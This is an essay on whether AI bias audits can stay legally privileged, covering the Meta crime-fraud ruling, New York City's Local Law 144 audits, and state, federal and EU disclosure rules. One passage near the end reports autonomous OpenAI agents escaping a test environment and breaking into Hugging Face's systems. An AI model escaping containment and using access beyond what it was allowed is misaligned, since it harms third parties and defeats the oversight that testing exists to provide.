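An AI audit before release is more like a routine security test than a response to an attack. The study's findings on routine tests complicate both sides' arguments.

Courts rarely treat routine security tests as privileged. A federal court refused to let the health insurer Premera withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, calling them normal business functions even though lawyers had supervised them. If Burt is right that fear of discovery deters testing, companies should have been reluctant to run such tests. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) raised this as perhaps the most harmful possibility in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?*, but their finished study found little sign of it. Most interviewees thought the deterrent was more theoretical than real because the benefits of finding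 a weakness far outweighed the legal risk, although some lawyers worried that clients would test less.

This finding is the best available evidence against Burt's premise, and it comes from people who work with privilege every day. But it concerns security, where a company that ignores a weakness may be hacked and lose its own money. A biased hiring model mostly hurts the applicants, so fear of a lawsuit could weigh more heavily against testing it. The finding therefore probably understates how much that fear deters bias audits, though nobody has measured the difference.

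The study also gives critics of privilege little support, because most of the damage it found from privilege came in the response to attacks. A security team fighting an intruder can't wait for lawyers to negotiate a contract, and evidence may disappear in the meantime. A bias test has no such urgency, because an engineer can run it again next year if the company keeps the code and data, even if nobody wrote a report.

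Some of the bad habits did appear in routine security testing. Lawyers removed "dramatic language" from assessments or kept a damning one in draft, and one lawyer said that particularly negative reports never reached the client. Those lawyers mostly doubted that privilege would apply, so the reports might have been blunter if they had been sure of it.

The restrictions on circulation are harder to excuse in that way, because they help a company establish the privilege. But the engineers who build the next model need to know what went wrong with the last one. A report full of engineering advice may help them but also make the audit look to a judge like ordinary business work.

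Two-track testing is supposed to ease this conflict by giving engineers their own results. None of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed endorsed it as a way to protect confidentiality, and those who discussed it thought it cost too much. Target, the usual example of it, ran a separate investigation because the payment card companies required one. The cost may be lower for an AI company, whose product team would test the model anyway. But lawyers would still have a reason to keep that testing shallow, since it isn't privileged.

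### Meta and the crime-fraud exception

In the worst case, lawyers tell researchers to change a finding, rather than just restricting who sees it. Some of this conduct falls under the crime-fraud exception in US law, which denies privilege to communications in which a client seeks a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. Courts don't require proof that the crime or fraud took place. In the District of Columbia, the party challenging privilege has to show probable cause to believe that the client consulted the lawyer for that purpose and misused the advice.

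The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users. Meta handed over four internal documents in discovery, then tried to take them back, claiming privilege. The documents were messages from November 2022 to July 2023 in which Meta's researchers recounted to each other what the company's lawyers had told them. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court rejected that claim on 23 October 2025 in the *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

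By her account, two of the documents relayed advice to remove parts of the research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. A third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives about harmful content. Meta was already facing related lawsuits when the lawyers gave this advice, and Williams found probable cause to believe that the company had sought and followed it to obscure its liability. She applied the exception to "misconduct" that undermines the court process, as well as to crime and fraud.

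Meta argued in court that the District had not shown probable cause. It also said publicly that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams did not decide whether Meta had acted on the advice, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025) also noted. Her order therefore supports a serious suspicion that Meta suppressed research, but it is not a finding that Meta did so.

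Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, accusing Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the documents (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). But the same month, a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). These were probably the same documents, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, which backed Meta, lists the California order as a dispute over "Four Meta Documents".

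In July 2026 the District's highest court declined to overturn Williams's decision. According to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*, the court held that Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to relief. That standard is demanding, so the court could leave the order in place without endorsing it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) calls the order an "expansion" of the exception, and it may be right.

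Meta's use of privilege has also caused it trouble in the California litigation over social media addiction, where a federal judge ordered the company to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents. Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told* reports that the plaintiffs had complained of a "culture of privilege abuse" and cited Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual shorthand for a privileged document.

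The Meta documents concerned research on users, not an audit of an AI model, and an ordinary privileged audit would not come close to triggering the crime-fraud exception. But the case complicates the advice that law firms drew from the Workday ruling. Workday kept its tests confidential by showing that lawyers had shaped them, while Meta lost privilege over its documents in the District because lawyers had tried to shape the research. The most likely distinction is that Workday's lawyers chose data to help them advise the company, while Meta's lawyers appeared to be reducing the evidence against it. A company would run less risk of losing privilege if its lawyers decided what to test beforehand and did not interfere with the findings afterwards.

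## Where the law requires an audit

An audit mandate is a law that requires a company to test or assess an AI system, and often to publish the results or give them to a regulator. Such an audit is hard to keep privileged. According to Gibson Dunn's *Attorney Client Privilege Considerations in Corporate Investigations and Internal Audits* (2025), an audit qualifies only if at least one of its purposes is to help a lawyer give legal advice, and most federal courts apply a stricter primary-purpose test. A company that must audit a tool before using it would commission the audit even if it didn't want legal advice. Giving the results to a regulator can also weaken a privilege claim. Workday's claim was helped by the fact that its test data had not gone to a regulator.

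The auditor's role is another obstacle. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to shield an accounting firm's workpapers from the tax authorities. New York Legal Ethics Reporter's *Role of Company Lawyers Who Deal with Auditors* reprints the Court's reasoning that an independent auditor assumes "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". A lawyer's duty is to the client, and a court would probably see an independent bias auditor as more like the accountant than the lawyer.

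### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants, or employees seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection sets out the test in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor can't have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor during the audit.

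The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and leave it there for at least six months after it last uses the tool. The summary includes the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection or scoring rates and the impact ratios. Under this law, the employer may use the tool whatever the results. In one of the rule's examples, white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. The city's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers need not act on the results, though discrimination law still applies.

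The posted summary can't be confidential. Employers don't have to post the auditor's full report, but a plaintiff would have a good argument for getting it, because the auditor wrote it to meet the city's requirement. A lawyer's separate memo on what the ratios mean for the employer could still be privileged.

The employer should be careful about showing that memo to the auditor. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, a New York appeals court held in December 2023 that the National Rifle Association had waived attorney-client privilege over a document by disclosing it to its outside auditor. That case did not involve AI, and in the Workday case Magistrate Judge Beeler rejected a waiver argument based on test data given to an outside auditor. But a memo of legal advice is riskier to share than a data set the auditor needs.

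### What employers published

Very few employers posted audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers counted 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied when asked. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

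Neither study could show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could therefore use the same model and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge the decision. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean that the employer broke the law, that its tool isn't covered, or that it doesn't use one.

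The two studies differ on how much bias the audits revealed, largely because one counted impact ratios and the other counted audits. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, so if 2.3% of ratios were low, independently of one another, about 40% of audits would include at least one. The later study also had a larger sample.

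The audits were also weak evidence about the tools. In 83% of them, some applicants' race or sex was missing. Gerchick and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and there are *x* unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*).

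The city's own example shows how wide that range can be. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84, but 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the group's selection rate could be from 27% to 66%, and its ratio to the white selection rate from 0.51 to 1.27. Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

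Some audits used invented data, which the rule allows when an employer has too few real records. In at least one, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit showed nothing about how the tool treats applicants.

### Did lawyers advise employers to withhold audits?

Employers had a motive to hide a bad result, because a posted ratio below 0.8 would help a plaintiff bring a discrimination suit. Such a suit could cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

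Some evidence suggests that employers acted on this motive. Wright and colleagues write that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. They attribute this to interviews for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, but that study's published findings don't include it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer didn't reply when they asked why, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

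Wright and colleagues suggest that counsel "may advise" a client that breaking the law is less risky than giving plaintiffs evidence, but this is a guess, and they cite no lawyer or employer who said so.

Lawyers helped employers conclude that the law didn't apply to them. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* (2023) collected the justifications that lawyers and auditors were hearing. One auditor said several clients had put audits aside after the final rule changed a definition because, they said, people were involved enough in their hiring decisions. Jey Kumarasamy, then Burt's colleague at Luminos.Law, said many companies were "reasonably taking the position" that their tools didn't outweigh other factors. He had also seen companies discuss whether to stop using AI tools for New York jobs. Some companies may have read "publish" to mean showing the audit only to candidates.

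Those accounts fit the other evidence. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues had to negotiate with lawyers over whether a system was covered. So lawyers probably reduced the number of published audits, mostly by reading the law narrowly. There is much less evidence that they told clients to suppress audits the law clearly required.

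Burt's argument predicts something like this outcome, since the city asked employers to publish evidence against themselves without offering them legal protection. But weak enforcement could also explain it. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city had checked 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. When the staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three-quarters never reached the right department. The department that enforces the law agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. If it now enforces the law properly and employers still don't publish, fear of lawsuits will become a more likely explanation.

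### A private trial run

An employer that intends to publish can still have lawyers direct a private test first, using the city's calculations, and then repair or replace the tool before the independent audit. DLA Piper recommends something similar, a "privileged review" of existing audits to find and fix gaps. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed sold "pre-audit" services that helped companies organise their data, and others worked at law firms. These examples don't show how many employers run the whole audit privately first.

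A private test could also find more than the official one. Local Law 144 doesn't require tests for age or disability bias, both of which are at issue in the Workday lawsuit. The city also forbids auditors to infer an applicant's race or sex, so they have to leave out anyone who didn't disclose it. McCormack and Schwarz's *Biased Algorithms are Deciding Who Gets Hired* describes an audit that covered 10 million applications and left out almost 40 million because the applicant's race was unknown. Lawyers could ask a data scientist to estimate race in those records and see whether the results changed.

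The danger is that the company uses the private results to change the audit instead of the tool. The city has no specific rule about which historical data an employer must use. An employer can limit the audit to one region or period, though the summary should explain why. It can also combine its records with those of other employers. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but insisted that the firm would never do it. Gerchick and colleagues cite other researchers who call this "discrimination-hacking", a term based on the practice of rerunning a statistical analysis until it gives the desired answer.

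A preview could help an employer pass without changing its model. Suppose the earlier hiring model, with its impact ratio of 0.70, assesses 250 applicants from each group every quarter. By a rough calculation, chance alone would lift the ratio to 0.80 or more in about one quarter in five. An employer that could look at four quarters and choose the best would then have a passing result more than half the time. If the trial were privileged, outsiders would not see the other three quarters.

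This objection is stronger than the general complaint about secrecy, because the public would get a misleading number instead of none. But it is also easier to fix. If a city required every audit to use all applicants from the previous 12 months, employers would gain little from a preview except the chance to repair the tool. Gerchick and colleagues also want employers to file their audits with the city and keep old ones online, since they found that some employers or auditors had replaced an earlier audit with a new one at the same web address. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

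### Who sees the results under other laws

Most other laws require less public disclosure than New York City's. Since January 2026, for example, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has banned discriminatory uses (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would have required companies that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring, to assess its impact. The attorney general could have demanded these assessments, but the public would not have seen them. Giving the attorney general privileged material would not have waived the privilege. The legislature delayed the act in 2025, so this clause is mainly useful here as an example of drafting. It would remove one of a company's main reasons not to cooperate with a regulator. But it could only preserve a privilege that already existed, and an assessment written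 to satisfy the statute might not be privileged. The clause also might not bind a federal court hearing a federal discrimination claim, because federal courts apply their own privilege rules to those claims.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied to developers of the most powerful models since January 2026, but it does not require an outside audit. The largest developers must publish their safety frameworks and their own summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, though they can redact these to protect trade secrets and security. They must also send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

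Companies can withhold a good deal from outsiders under such a law without claiming privilege. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. In the only external investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

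In the European Union, regulators will be the main readers of test results. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, to keep technical documentation with test results and give it to the authorities on request. The authorities must protect confidential information, and the public database of high-risk systems does not include the full test file. These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A vendor that sells the same model in Europe and the United States will then have test results prepared for regulators, and will struggle to claim privilege over them if an American plaintiff requests them.

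### When testing counts as a defence

Some laws give a company credit for testing without requiring an audit. California's civil rights rules on automated employment decisions, in force since October 2025, make anti-bias testing relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence. A court can consider the testing's quality, how recent it was, its results, and how the employer responded. A lack of testing can count against the employer.

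Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans AI built or used with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough by itself to prove that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing, including red teaming.

Both laws put a company that keeps a test secret at a disadvantage. An employer in California can't rely on a test's quality in court and then withhold the results. In Texas, a company that says it discovered a violation through red teaming has to prove when and how, which puts the test in dispute. It might prove this with an engineer's testimony and the repair records while withholding the lawyers' advice, but the court would decide what else the company had to disclose in fairness.

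The sensible course is to run one good test for disclosure and keep the lawyers' analysis separate. This is a version of two-track testing in which the open track, not the privileged one, matters more, because the open test has to be thorough enough to persuade a court. A company that puts all its serious testing under privilege will have little evidence to offer in its defence.

### The self-test privilege in lending

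In 1996 Congress added a self-test privilege for lenders to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, a lender can withhold the results of a voluntary test of its own compliance from regulators and from applicants who sue under the act, even if no lawyer was involved. The privilege also covers the data the test created and any analysis of the results.

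If the test shows that a violation more likely than not occurred, the lender must identify its likely cause and extent and take steps to remedy it. The lender must also compensate or otherwise help applicants the test identified as probable victims, with some exceptions, such as people hired to pose as borrowers. Taking these steps is not an admission that the lender broke the law.

A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of the test results to an applicant, a regulator or the public, uses them as a defence, or can't produce the records needed to decide whether the privilege applies. Some information is never protected, including whether the lender ran a test, what method it used and what period the test covered. Once a court has found a violation, or the lender has admitted one, the results can be used to set the penalty or remedy.

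The privilege covers much less than Burt would need. It protects a test only if the test creates information that the lender couldn't get from its existing records. Sending people to pose as borrowers qualifies, and running invented applicants through a credit model probably would too. A statistical analysis of past loan files doesn't qualify, although it is the most natural way to test a lending model for bias and Local Law 144 audits normally work the same way. Tests required by law don't qualify either. The privilege applies only to claims under the credit act, and housing law has a similar one, so a plaintiff suing under another statute might still get the results.

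An employment version could drop the restriction on existing records. It could protect a company's analysis but not the underlying facts, much as Schwarcz and colleagues propose for cyberattacks. This would address Burt's concern more directly than attorney-client privilege does, because the protection would not require a lawyer's involvement.

Critics would gain the duty to correct, which attorney-client privilege does not impose. A company that found an impact ratio of 0.70 and kept selling the model unchanged would risk losing protection for the test if the result pointed to a probable violation. The duty would be hard to enforce, because nobody checks the correction unless someone challenges the privilege, and rejected applicants rarely know that a test was run. A legislature could address this by requiring companies to tell a regulator that they had run a test and what they had changed,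 without handing over the results. Journalists and the public would still not see the ratios, so critics who want published audits would have good reason to reject the bargain.
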